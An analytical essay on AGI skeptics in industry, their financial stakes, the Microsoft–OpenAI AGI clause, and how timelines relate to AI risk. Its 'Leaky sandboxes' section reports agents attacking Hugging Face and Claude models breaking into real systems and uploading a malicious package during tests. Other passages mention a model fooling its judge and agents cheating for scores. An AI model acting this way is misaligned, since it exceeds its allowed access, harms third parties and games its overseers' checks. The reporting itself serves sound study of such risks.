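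### Selling usefulness instead of AGI

IBM and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sell AI to businesses but do not make the most capable models. They benefit if customers care more about cost and security than about which company is closest to AGI.

Krishna is open about this strategy. In the podcast episode where he gave his 1% estimate, he said he would not try to compete with Google on a chatbot, because IBM lacked the "brand permission", according to the transcript in The Verge's *Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans*. Arab News' *IBM sets out AI business blueprint with quantum in sight* reports that IBM instead directs customers' work to a range of models, many from partners.

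Ten months before the podcast, Krishna (2025) denied in an opinion article, *IBM CEO*, that AGI was "around the corner". He also promoted small, specialized models and said that IBM's work with them had cut the cost of running AI by up to 30 times. His main example was the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained a model for about $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run, not the earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips. Cheaper training is also odd evidence for a long timeline, since it lets every laboratory try more ideas for the same money.

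IBM has reason to fear rapid progress too. Reuters' *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000* (2026) reports that the company's shares fell 13.2% on February 23, 2026, after Anthropic said that Claude Code could help modernize programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks run on IBM computers. It was the shares' worst day since October 2000. A chief executive in that position might well play down AI in general, but doubting AGI would not reassure a careful shareholder, because a tool that rewrites COBOL threatens IBM whether or not it leads to AGI.

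IBM doesn't always lose when a leading model improves, because its own coding product, Bob, uses Anthropic's Claude, as IBM told investors in its results for the last quarter of 2025. Krishna also made claims on the podcast that helped the companies he was criticizing. He denied that AI was a bubble, and thought that a dollar could buy at least 30 times as much AI computing in five years. His $8 trillion estimate for the world's planned data centers used 2025 prices, so by his own forecast the same capacity would cost far less to build later.

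A better sign of bias is how differently Krishna treated two uncertain technologies in that conversation. IBM has invested heavily in quantum computers, which use quantum physics to attack some problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. Krishna gave them a 20% to 30% chance of doing something remarkable within three and a half years, and much better odds within five. In support, he cited 300 organizations trying out the machines, 650,000 users of IBM's free quantum software, and consultants' estimates of $400 billion to $700 billion of value a year. Most of this is evidence of demand and doesn't show that IBM can build useful quantum computers. Still, he offered evidence for IBM's bet and none for his 1% estimate for AGI.

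Nick Frosst, a co-founder of Cohere, told CNBC (2025) that companies ask him about automating payroll and detecting fraud, and that "no one has ever asked me about achieving AGI". He meets many customers, so this is good evidence of what they want to buy, but not of what researchers can build, which customers have no reason to know.

BetaKit's *Academically disingenuous* reports that in September 2025 Frosst said adding computing power to language models would not necessarily bring AGI closer, and called Sam Altman's warnings and promises about it "academically disingenuous". He defines AGI as "treating a computer like a person", which describes how people treat machines more than what machines could do. His company, Cohere, had just raised $500 million, far less than its larger rivals, and was designing models that could run on two chips. Sacra's *Cohere* puts its valuation at $20.5 billion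 in 2026, three times the 2025 figure, so a company can evidently do well without promising AGI.

In 2024, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called extra computing power the "dumbest" way to improve a model but also the most "trustworthy", BetaKit reports. Calling it trustworthy helps Cohere's richer competitors, so that claim deserves more weight than Frosst's doubts about scaling.

### The contract that depended on AGI

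Microsoft had a more direct interest in the word "AGI", because for several years it stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's new technology if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI.

The arrangement began in 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and OpenAI agreed to license its "pre-AGI technologies". The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This definition leaves a lot of room for argument over what counts as "most" work and who decides. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare it too early.

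*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a 2023 agreement that reportedly added a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could earn the maximum profit due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft aimed for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). If OpenAI had to meet the financial test, declaring AGI in 2025 would have been very hard to defend.

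The two companies were still arguing about the clause that year. Microsoft refused to approve a new contract unless it kept exclusive access to OpenAI's technology after AGI, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Futurism summarizes. Windows Central wrote that OpenAI executives had reportedly discussed declaring AGI based on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. OpenAI thus had a motive to call an impressive but narrow system AGI, and Microsoft had a motive to object.

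In October 2025 they signed a new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) described. It had these main terms:

- An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI.
- Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
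- The companies would share revenue until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft could try to build AGI itself, alone or with other companies.

AGI still mattered under this agreement, but much less, and most of its remaining role ended on April 27, 2026, when the companies changed the terms again. According to OpenAI (2026), it now pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a fixed total, and Microsoft's license runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

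Nadella's statements fit this history well. In February 2025, when OpenAI could still hurt Microsoft by declaring AGI on its own, he dismissed "self-claiming some AGI milestone". In November 2026, seven months after the clause ended, he called himself "AGI-pilled". Other explanations are possible, since AI improved enormously between the two statements and his test of economic growth stayed about the same.

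The contract gave Nadella no reason to think that AI would improve slowly. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI in October 2025, a stake worth some $135 billion, and would profit from anything that made OpenAI's models more useful. It would gain most from a system that could do most people's work but that nobody called AGI. This explains why Nadella would object to the label, but his objection shouldn't count as an insider's view that the technology was far off.

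### Open models and regulation

Companies that depend on open models benefit if lawmakers think dangerous AI is decades away. Anyone can download an open model's weights, and the developer cannot take them back, so lawmakers who think dangerous AI is only a few years away have more reason to restrict such releases.

Meta was the largest of these companies for several years. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be safer than closed ones and noted that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models. LeCun had told the *Financial Times* in October 2023 that it was premature to debate existential risk before anyone could design a system that learns as well as a cat, and that regulating AI research would entrench the biggest companies.

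Krishna made a similar connection in his article, where he denied that AGI is near and wrote that the answer to Chinese competition "isn’t restricting progress" and that smaller open models were the future. IBM sells services built around such models, and in December 2023 it had launched the AI Alliance with Meta to promote open AI. Frosst told the podcast *20VC* that the worst possible regulation would pick a "random benchmark", treat it as a sign of AGI and stop development on that basis. He has a point about benchmarks, since high scores on the ARC puzzles did not mean AGI. But such a rule would restrict companies like his, and it would look much more sensible to someone who expected AGI in two years.

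Meta's interests had changed by July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "in sight" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. LeCun kept the same opinion of language models, which suggests he had not only been repeating company policy.

### Did the doubt or the stake come first?

If a financial stake caused someone's doubts, the doubts should appear after the person acquired the stake. The table compares the dates of early public statements of each doubt with the date of the skeptic's most obvious stake.

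| Person | Early statement | Stake | Which came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| François Chollet | 2019 | Ndea, founded in 2024 | Doubt, by five years |
| Yann LeCun | Late 2021 | AMI Labs, from late 2025 | Doubt, by four years |
| Richard Sutton | Sept. 2025 | Oak Lab, by Aug. 2026 | Doubt, though he already worked at Keen Technologies |
| Ilya Sutskever | Dec. 2024 | Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | Stake |
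| Satya Nadella | Feb. 2025 | AGI clause, 2019 to 2026 | Stake |
| Arvind Krishna | Feb. 2025 | Chief executive of IBM since 2020 | Stake |
| Nick Frosst | Jan. 2025 | Cohere, founded in 2019 | Stake |

LeCun's financial stake in his company cannot explain how he came to his view. He published his plan for machines with world models in June 2022, more than three years before he had a company to finance. While at Meta, he also kept criticizing the kind of model his employer was spending billions to build, which is hard to explain as self-interest. But he did have a professional stake, because his research group was developing the alternative and needed funds and staff. After more than 15 years of work on learning from video, he would also find it painful to conclude that language models had made that work unnecessary.

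A stake can also lead someone to hold on to a belief after the evidence has turned against it. Before 2026, LeCun could have said that language models were learning to handle the physical world and suffered only some embarrassment. If he said so now, he would undermine the reason investors gave him a billion dollars. His stake in AMI Labs is therefore a reason to discount his dismissals of new results, such as any reply he makes to Apple's experiments with robot arms, but not his arguments from 2022.

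Chollet has done better on this test than most. He left Google to start Ndea, which is trying to build AGI, and in 2025 he shortened his AGI timeline after a language model did well on his own benchmark. The shorter timeline suited his company, but he also had to admit that a rival method was working.

Sutskever's case looks worse. In March 2023, as OpenAI's chief scientist, he told Patel that he disputed the claim that next-token prediction could not surpass human performance. In December 2024, six months after founding Safe Superintelligence, he told a conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, and a year later he said present methods would peter out. Each position suited the company he worked for at the time. He may have learned from results that outsiders have not seen, and many researchers with no such interest also came to doubt pretraining in those years. But he keeps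 his ideas about the missing principle secret, so others cannot check them, and his forecast of 5 to 20 years deserves less trust than LeCun's published experiments.

The dates are less informative about Krishna and Frosst, who had their jobs long before they made these statements. They might hold the same opinions if they worked elsewhere, or they might have chosen their strategies because of those opinions. Their statements about business customers come from experience, but their estimates of the odds of AGI add very little to the case for a long timeline.

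Karpathy's change of mind about coding agents went the other way, from doubt to enthusiasm, but it also came before the job that might have explained it. He joined Anthropic in May 2026, Axios reported, months after he began praising the agents. He could have been hoping for such a job all along, but the long lists of the agents' faults he was also publishing gave no sign of it. Although Anthropic's chief executive is among the best-known forecasters of early AGI, Karpathy has not publicly shortened his ten-year estimate since joining.

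## Do long timelines mean little concern about AI risk?

People often assume that anyone who doubts AGI is near must also doubt that it is dangerous. LeCun does hold both views, but Sutskever expects to wait 5 to 20 years and is very worried. The two questions are separate because the risk over any period is the product of two probabilities:

P(disaster) = P(AGI arrives in the period) × P(disaster | AGI arrives)

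A timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive. How dangerous AGI would be depends on other things, such as whether people can control the system and who owns it. The table compares two imaginary people. One has a short timeline but thinks AGI would have only a 2% chance of causing a disaster. The other has a long timeline and puts that chance at 20%.

| | Short timeline, 2% danger | Long timeline, 20% danger |
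|---|---|---|
| AGI within 5 years | 60% | 3% |
| Disaster within 5 years | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| AGI within 30 years | 95% | 50% |
| Disaster within 30 years | 1.9% | 10% |

The person with the short timeline sees twice as much risk as the other over five years, but about a fifth as much over 30 years.

The formula leaves out harm from AI that falls short of AGI. It also holds the danger of AGI fixed, no matter when AGI arrives. A long timeline is some reason to worry less if people use the extra time to prepare, because AGI might then be safer.

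### Where the insiders stand

| Person | Timeline | View of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Not before about 2031 | Not worried about extinction |
| Ilya Sutskever | 5 to 20 years (Nov. 2025) | Very worried |
| Andrej Karpathy | About 10 years (Oct. 2025) | Expects a gradual loss of control |
| Richard Sutton | None given | AI will succeed humanity, perhaps for the better |
| Jensen Huang | About 5 years (March 2024) | No chance of the world ending by 2030 |
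| Dario Amodei | 2026 or 2027 (2025) | Very worried |

Sutskever was worried about AI risk before he gave his present forecast. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), he and his colleague Jan Leike wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction. In November 2025 he told Patel that AI doesn't yet feel powerful because it makes so many mistakes. He predicted that companies would become much more paranoid about safety once AI began to feel powerful.

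Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, combines a short timeline with less concern about risk. Reuters reported in March 2024 that he expected AI to pass any human test within five years, which would make it AGI by one definition. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) quotes him as saying there is "a 0% chance" that 2030 will be the end of the world. He accepts that safety concerns are legitimate but sees safety mainly as an engineering problem. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "in sight". According to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he opposes such a slowdown and thinks competition will push companies to make their models safe.

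### Not clever enough yet

LeCun has dismissed the danger for years. In 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", according to *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023).

One of his reasons depends on timelines. In Seoul on October 12, 2026, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, 박 reported. This is a good reason not to expect a takeover by the models of 2026, but it gets weaker as models improve. Someone who expected AGI in 2028 could agree with it today and still be alarmed.

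LeCun's other reasons would be just as strong, or as weak, if AGI were two years away.

### Does gradual progress keep people in control?

LeCun also said in Seoul that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a system with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and dominate people. If he is right, people should see small problems first and have a chance to fix them before large ones appear. But gradual progress can still be fast. AI went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to mastering it in less than six months, and most legislatures take longer than that to pass a law.

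Karpathy also expects gradual progress, and it makes him nervous. He told Patel in October 2025 that the most likely outcome was a "gradual loss of control and understanding". People would add AI to one process after another, and fewer and fewer of them would understand how it all worked. Patel objected that losing understanding doesn't have to mean losing control, since the US president has enormous power without understanding most of what the government does. Karpathy accepted the distinction but said he expected people to lose both.

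Karpathy imagined many competing AI systems that slowly become more independent, with some going rogue and others fighting them off. Each system might still be acting for some person, but society as a whole would no longer get the outcomes it wants. He said this was the sort of thing he would write in a science fiction novel, so it is not a precise forecast.

Still, it exposes a gap in LeCun's argument. Gradual change gives people time to react only if some step alarms them enough to stop. Suppose a bank lets AI agents approve small loans, then slightly larger ones. The bank never has a strong reason to object, but after ten years it may have nobody on staff who can judge a loan application.

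### Guardrails

LeCun thinks engineers can build safety into an AI that plans with a world model. A system has to predict the consequences of its actions, he argued in Seoul, because otherwise nobody can be sure that it will act safely, according to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*. One simple way to write such a design is

choose the action a that minimizes C(s′), subject to G(s′) ≤ 0, where s′ = W(s, a)

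Here s is the current state of the world, W is the world model and s′ is the state it predicts. C measures how far that state is from the goal, and G is above zero if the state breaks a safety rule. The system discards any action whose predicted result breaks a rule, however well it serves the goal. LeCun admitted that building this would not be simple but considered it an engineering problem, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026) on the Chinese financial site 金融界.

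The design has an advantage over current practice. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the training. A separate check would run before every action, whatever the user typed.

But the check is only as good as the prediction, and V-JEPA 2's predictions got worse the further ahead they went. Searching for the best action also tends to find the mistakes in the check. V-JEPA 2's planner considers 8,000 movements before it makes one. Suppose that 100 of a planner's options are dangerous shortcuts that score better than any safe action, and that the check catches each of them 99% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one shortcut gets through is

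1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and the planner would then choose it. Karpathy described the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a model learned to fool its judge with a string of nonsense.

Some rules are also hard to write down. Engineers can define a safe speed for a robot arm near a person, but a rule against misleading customers is much harder to define because it concerns what people believe.

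This argument also depends on LeCun's claim about the route to AGI, because it applies to the machines his company hopes to build. He said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, but conceded that fine-tuning alone cannot fully constrain them. If a language model becomes AGI first, his best argument about safety will not apply to it.

LeCun said that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Jets became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and regulators made manufacturers fix the cause. People who fear that AI could cause human extinction doubt that its developers can learn this way, because nobody would survive such an accident to investigate it.

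### Leaky sandboxes

*AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun had "zero concerns" about incidents such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, which he called "leaky and horribly designed".

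*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) supports one part of this explanation, LeCun's claim that the sandbox was faulty. It covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

But Anthropic also judged the models' behavior misaligned. They had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, and one of them uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A better sandbox would have prevented the damage without making the models less reckless. This recklessness matters because customers deliberately give many agents internet access.

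The safety organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test with about 1,200 agents. Ajeya Cotra of METR called relying only on stronger security "a losing battle", fnnews (2026) reports. She argued that agents will keep looking for ways to cheat as long as developers reward high scores earned by breaking the rules. If so, LeCun's remark that the agents did what they were asked is not very reassuring. OpenAI wanted to measure their hacking skill and did not want them to attack another company.

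These incidents are evidence that an agent can do harm while pursuing an ordinary task, but only weak evidence that AI will try to seize power. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases, and the models were pursuing the tasks they had been given.

LeCun also expects AI to favor defenders over hackers in the long run, because defenders have more resources and can share what they learn more openly. That may be true of large companies, but companies that lack security expertise may not benefit much. LeCun himself blamed recent AI-related attacks on South Korean financial firms partly on such companies.

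Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, says that humanity is "losing control" of AI. He considers autonomous agents the central threat, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Forlini notes that LeCun is the only one of the three winners who is not deeply concerned.

### The quarrel with Amodei

LeCun's dispute with Amodei has become personal. While still at Meta, he wrote on Threads that Amodei was a "doomer" who nevertheless "keeps working on 'AGI'", The Decoder reported. LeCun said Amodei was either dishonest or corrupt, or else believed that only he was enlightened enough to have such a powerful tool. In October 2026 LeCun called him "completely deluded" and "crazy". He also blamed effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose followers have long worried about AI, for "paranoia" inside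 the laboratories. Amodei denies being a follower.

Another possible explanation is that Amodei thinks someone will build AGI anyway and that a careful company at the front makes a disaster less likely. Anthropic has long defended its work this way. A sincere person could believe this argument, though it is convenient for Anthropic and may be wrong, because another competitor can also make every company hurry.

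Capacity reported that LeCun has also told people not to listen to chief executives, because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power" of their products. This is a reasonable caution about claims that AI is powerful, but it applies less well to warnings that AI could kill everyone. LeCun himself described those warnings to Forlini as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If he is right, a wish to sell more AI is a poor explanation for them.

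They also disagree about jobs. In April 2026, LeCun said that Amodei "knows absolutely nothing" about how technological revolutions affect the labor market, and that AI leaders are not qualified to predict employment, according to Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026). He has a point, since someone can know how to train a network without knowing much about how companies hire. By the same standard, his expertise doesn't justify much certainty about what governments, companies and criminals would do with AGI.

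### Sutton's successors

Sutton might give a higher probability than Amodei to AI taking over from people, but he doesn't regard that as a disaster. He told Patel in September 2025 that succession to digital intelligence, or to humans augmented by it, was inevitable. He gave four reasons:

1. Humanity has no government or organization that can decide for everyone how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
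3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

None of these steps has a date, so the argument would be the same for 2030 or 2130. The last step is probably the weakest, because the most intelligent people do not generally run countries, and a very capable machine might keep serving people if it were designed well. The first step also proves less than Sutton needs, since countries without a common government still agreed to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals.

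Sutton encourages people to think positively about succession. In his account, dust formed stars, stars formed planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing beings that it designs. He thinks people can choose to see these beings as their offspring and be proud of them, or to be horrified.

Patel replied that kinship guarantees nothing, because the Nazis were human too. Sutton said that most people already have little influence over the world, and that he is open to change because he thinks the world's present state is "pretty bad". He also wanted any change to be voluntary. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that succession is inevitable, since people cannot freely agree to something they cannot refuse. He acknowledged that some possible outcomes are bad.

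### Do timelines and worry go together in surveys?

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Taken together, the researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The median respondent also saw a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. So long timelines and some concern are both normal in the field. But these group results do not show whether the respondents with the shortest timelines were also the most worried.

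*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closer to separating the two questions. Its 22 participants were split evenly between people concerned about AI and skeptics. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important work by 2100, so almost none of their disagreement about risk was about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by then, and the skeptics gave 0.12%. Dividing these figures by 90% gives the chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives, which is about 22% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the skeptics.

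Time did matter in another way, because many of the skeptics evidently expected serious trouble, but long after powerful AI arrived. Asked about the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as a large fall in population, and the concerned group gave 40%. The study had only 22 participants, whom the researchers had chosen because they disagreed, so it explains the dispute better than it measures how common each view is.

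In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they broadly fell into two groups, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Of the experts surveyed, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival.

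The least concerned experts knew the least about such ideas. They may have been unconcerned because they knew so little, or they may have thought the danger too silly to read about. Neither explanation fits LeCun, who has argued about these ideas in public for years. But he fits the division that Field found, because he expects people to be able to control even very capable machines.

### What a long timeline does change

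A long timeline gives researchers and lawmakers more time, but perhaps less than the word "long" suggests. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, pointed out in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that predicting human-level AI before 2050 used to be a bold claim. By 2025, people who expected it in 10 or 20 years, such as Karpathy and Sutskever, counted as skeptics.

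Ten years is a short time for governments to make laws. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, though many of its requirements were set to start later. At that speed, a law proposed at the end of 2026 would come into force in the spring of 2030, and lawmakers could pass two such laws in succession before 2035.

Timelines also affect whether a pause is worthwhile. A one-year pause delays new medicines and other benefits by about a year, whenever AGI is due. It adds 50% to the time left for preparation if AGI is two years away, but only 5% if AGI is 20 years away. LeCun has a further reason to reject a slowdown. If AGI will be a new kind of machine, pausing work on language models adds no preparation time, and some of the research on making them safe will be useless. Test environments that don't leak would still be useful, as would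 rules about who is liable for an AI's actions.

If AGI is far off, most of the harm from AI in the next decade will come from weaker systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not AGI, and neither are the AI tools that criminals use for scams. Someone with a long timeline therefore has good reason to put security and fraud prevention ahead of extinction risk for now. The same goes for retraining workers if jobs disappear.

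A forecast of ten years also leaves some chance of a much earlier arrival. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and the chance is the same every year, then the chance that it arrives within three years is

1 − 0.5^(3/10) ≈ 19%

That estimate is too high for someone like Karpathy, who in 2025 thought researchers would have to solve several problems first. But a careful forecaster who had underestimated the progress of coding agents by several years would not put it at zero.

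## How do companies and online communities treat the dissenters?

LeCun criticized language models for years while his employer, Meta, spent billions of dollars on them. Smith reports that he worked there for 12 years, five as founding director of its AI research laboratory and seven as chief AI scientist. His last year shows what can happen to a senior dissenter when a company changes its strategy, though most public information about that year comes from him.

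### LeCun's last year at Meta

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a language model that flopped. LeCun said in a January 2026 interview with the *Financial Times* that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, so the results "were fudged a little bit". Mark Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved, LeCun said, according to The Decoder's summary of the interview, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, so he may not have seen this himself.

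In June 2025 Zuckerberg announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. To help lead it, he hired Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of the data company Scale AI, as part of a $14.3 billion investment in Scale, according to Storyboard18 (2026). Wang became LeCun's boss. In the interview, LeCun said that Wang, then 28, learned fast but had no research experience and didn't know what attracts or repels researchers. LeCun also said that Wang had not actively directed his work, Benzinga reported.

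LeCun called the new hires "completely LLM-pilled", meaning convinced that language models lead to superintelligence. He was sure that many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would like him to "not tell the world that LLMs basically are a dead end". He said his integrity as a scientist would not let him keep quiet, and that staying became "politically difficult". On November 18, 2025, he confirmed he was leaving.

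This account doesn't show that Meta tried to silence LeCun. He was guessing what his colleagues wanted, and the published summaries mention no order or threat. In September 2025, three months after Wang's arrival, he was still telling an audience at New York University that such models were doomed. Storyboard18 also reports that Zuckerberg supported his research on world models. LeCun's complaint about influence was more concrete. He said his side had produced many new ideas, but the product teams chose what was safe and proven. After June, people who disagreed with him ran the company's main AI effort.

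Meta did not immediately respond when Benzinga asked for comment. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) comes closest to defending the company. It argues that Meta needs good language models whether or not they lead to superintelligence, because all large technology companies now do, and it calls the "superintelligence" in the division's name "really just marketing". If that is right, Meta had a business reason to reorganize, whether or not it thought LeCun was wrong.

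LeCun has become "increasingly vocal" since he left Meta, according to a January 2026 *New York Times* article by Cade Metz, quoted in *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026). He may have been holding back while he worked there, but he also has a company to promote now.

### Did Karpathy pop the bubble?

Karpathy was running his own startup when he said in an October 2025 interview that AGI was about a decade away, so he had no employer to answer to. The reaction online was mostly about money. According to Roytburg, Prithvir Jhaveri, head of a prediction-market aggregator, wrote that if the interview "doesn't pop the AI bubble, nothing will". Podcast host John Coogan joked that investors should switch from AI stocks to "food, water, shelter, and guns", then added that things were not that bad.

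Elon Musk, who had predicted AGI by 2026, challenged Karpathy to a coding contest against Grok 5, a forthcoming model from Musk's company xAI. Karpathy replied that he would rather collaborate with it. Losing would not have disproved Karpathy's claim that agents could not do an employee's job, because the contest would have tested programming skill under fixed rules.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered the interview point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. His main objection was that Karpathy expected the next ten years of AI to look like the last ten. Mowshowitz thought progress should speed up because investment had grown enormously and AI was already helping researchers build better AI.

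He also disputed Karpathy's guess that only 10% to 20% of the economy is pure knowledge work. Mowshowitz asked Anthropic's Sonnet model for figures on American workers and counted half of every mixed job as knowledge work, which gave about 60% of all work. He assumed that this work is worth twice as much as the rest, so its share of economic value is

(0.6 × 2) / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1) = 75%

The inputs are rough, and Mowshowitz and Karpathy were counting different things. If AI took over a nurse's paperwork, that would count toward Mowshowitz's figure but not Karpathy's, because the rest of the nurse's job can't be done from home. Still, Karpathy's number probably understates how much of the economy AI could affect without robots.

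Another dispute was about self-driving cars, which Karpathy cited as a case of computers doing labor while the economy carried on as usual. Mowshowitz replied that Waymo's weekly rides had grown from 100,000 in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, out of roughly 100 million taxi and ride-hailing trips a week in America. A service with 0.25% of the market is too small to show up in national growth figures, however fast it is growing. This answers Karpathy's example well, but it doesn't show that growth will eventually jump.

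Mowshowitz agreed with more of Karpathy's interview than his tone suggests. He accepted that the models' trouble with unusual code was evidence for longer timelines. He also thought it was premature to call 2025 the year of agents, and guessed that 2026 might be that year instead. For software, his guess was right, and much closer than Karpathy's estimate of a decade.

Karpathy tried to correct the gloomy reading of his views in a post on X. He wrote that his timelines were five to ten times longer than those heard at a San Francisco "AI house party", but "still quite optimistic" compared with those of "a rising tide of AI deniers and skeptics". Taken literally, the first comparison means the party guests expected AGI in one to two years. Mowshowitz replied that those parties must be crazy, since the people he followed expected it in four to ten years.

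Coogan noticed that Karpathy's estimate of a decade was close to one from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If that means 2,000 to 4,000 days, the range runs from early 2030 to the autumn of 2035 and includes Karpathy's 2035. Altman added that it might take longer. People treated Karpathy's forecast as a blow to the industry, but Altman might have accepted it a year earlier.

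Investors mostly ignored the argument. Mowshowitz noted that Amazon's shares rose 1.6% even though its cloud service was down. Thirteen months later, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). The interview did not burst a bubble, but high share prices don't prove that there isn't one.

### What people do with a skeptic's words

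LeCun gave evidence to a group of British members of parliament in January 2026. Within days, CFA Institute's *AI Strategy After the LLM Boom* (2026) turned his testimony into advice for investment managers, under the line "Time to rethink AI exposure, deployment, and strategy". That goes somewhat beyond his technical claim that language models will not reach human-level intelligence. He also says they are useful and sometimes superhuman, for example at translation. An investor who sold shares because of his claim about intelligence might miss years of growing profits.

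Gary Marcus uses the skeptics to support his long-standing argument that language models have limits. After Sutton's interview in September 2025, Marcus welcomed him as an ally, and Sutton publicly saluted Marcus for having made that argument early and often. But the two men want nearly opposite remedies. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, while Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" warns researchers against building their own knowledge into machines. Their agreement makes it somewhat more likely that language models lack something, but it doesn't support either man's view of what that is.

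Coogan wrote that LeCun and others who expected slow progress "look great" after Karpathy's interview. Mowshowitz objected that forecasters should look good when events match their predictions, not when somebody else makes the same prediction. He was right, and his objection also applies to optimists who quote one another.

Apple's June 2025 paper on reasoning models got similar treatment. Marcus called it a possible knockout blow to language models, while some enthusiasts dismissed it as sour grapes from a company that was behind in AI. Many of them shared a reply by Alex Lawsen, which originally listed the model Claude Opus as lead author and which Lawsen later said he had meant partly as a joke. People on both sides exaggerated, but Apple removed the unsolvable puzzles Lawsen pointed out because anyone could verify that they were unsolvable.

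Dissenters also face ridicule online. When LeCun left Meta, one commenter on a programmers' forum wrote that he had "failed pretty bad at the LLM race". Another found this funny because LeCun's job had been research. On a blog popular with critics of language models, a reader dismissed every company working on world models and described LeCun's as making "generative video", the approach he rejects. These are individual posts and don't show how common such opinions are, but the blog comment shows that people who share LeCun's doubts may also misunderstand his alternative.

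### Money, crowds and insults

Famous dissenters have done well. LeCun's company raised over a billion dollars within months of his departure. Brown University reported that in April 2026 he told a standing-room-only crowd that "AI sucks", and that summer he received an enthusiastic welcome at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris. Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, hired Karpathy seven months after he called the code that agents wrote "slop". The leading laboratories' models scored poorly on Chollet's tests for years, and the laboratories responded by reporting their scores.

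The skeptics also insult people. LeCun says believers in scaling language models "took the pill, and now they're hypnotized", according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He has been even harsher about Amodei. In an older interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, he said that Marcus "has never contributed anything to AI", although the two agree that language models are not enough. Marcus called Eric Schmidt's forecast about AI and mathematics "pure fantasy" about a year before it came true. Such insults are weak evidence of who is right, and they make it harder for anyone to change their mind in public.

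### Is the industry an echo chamber?

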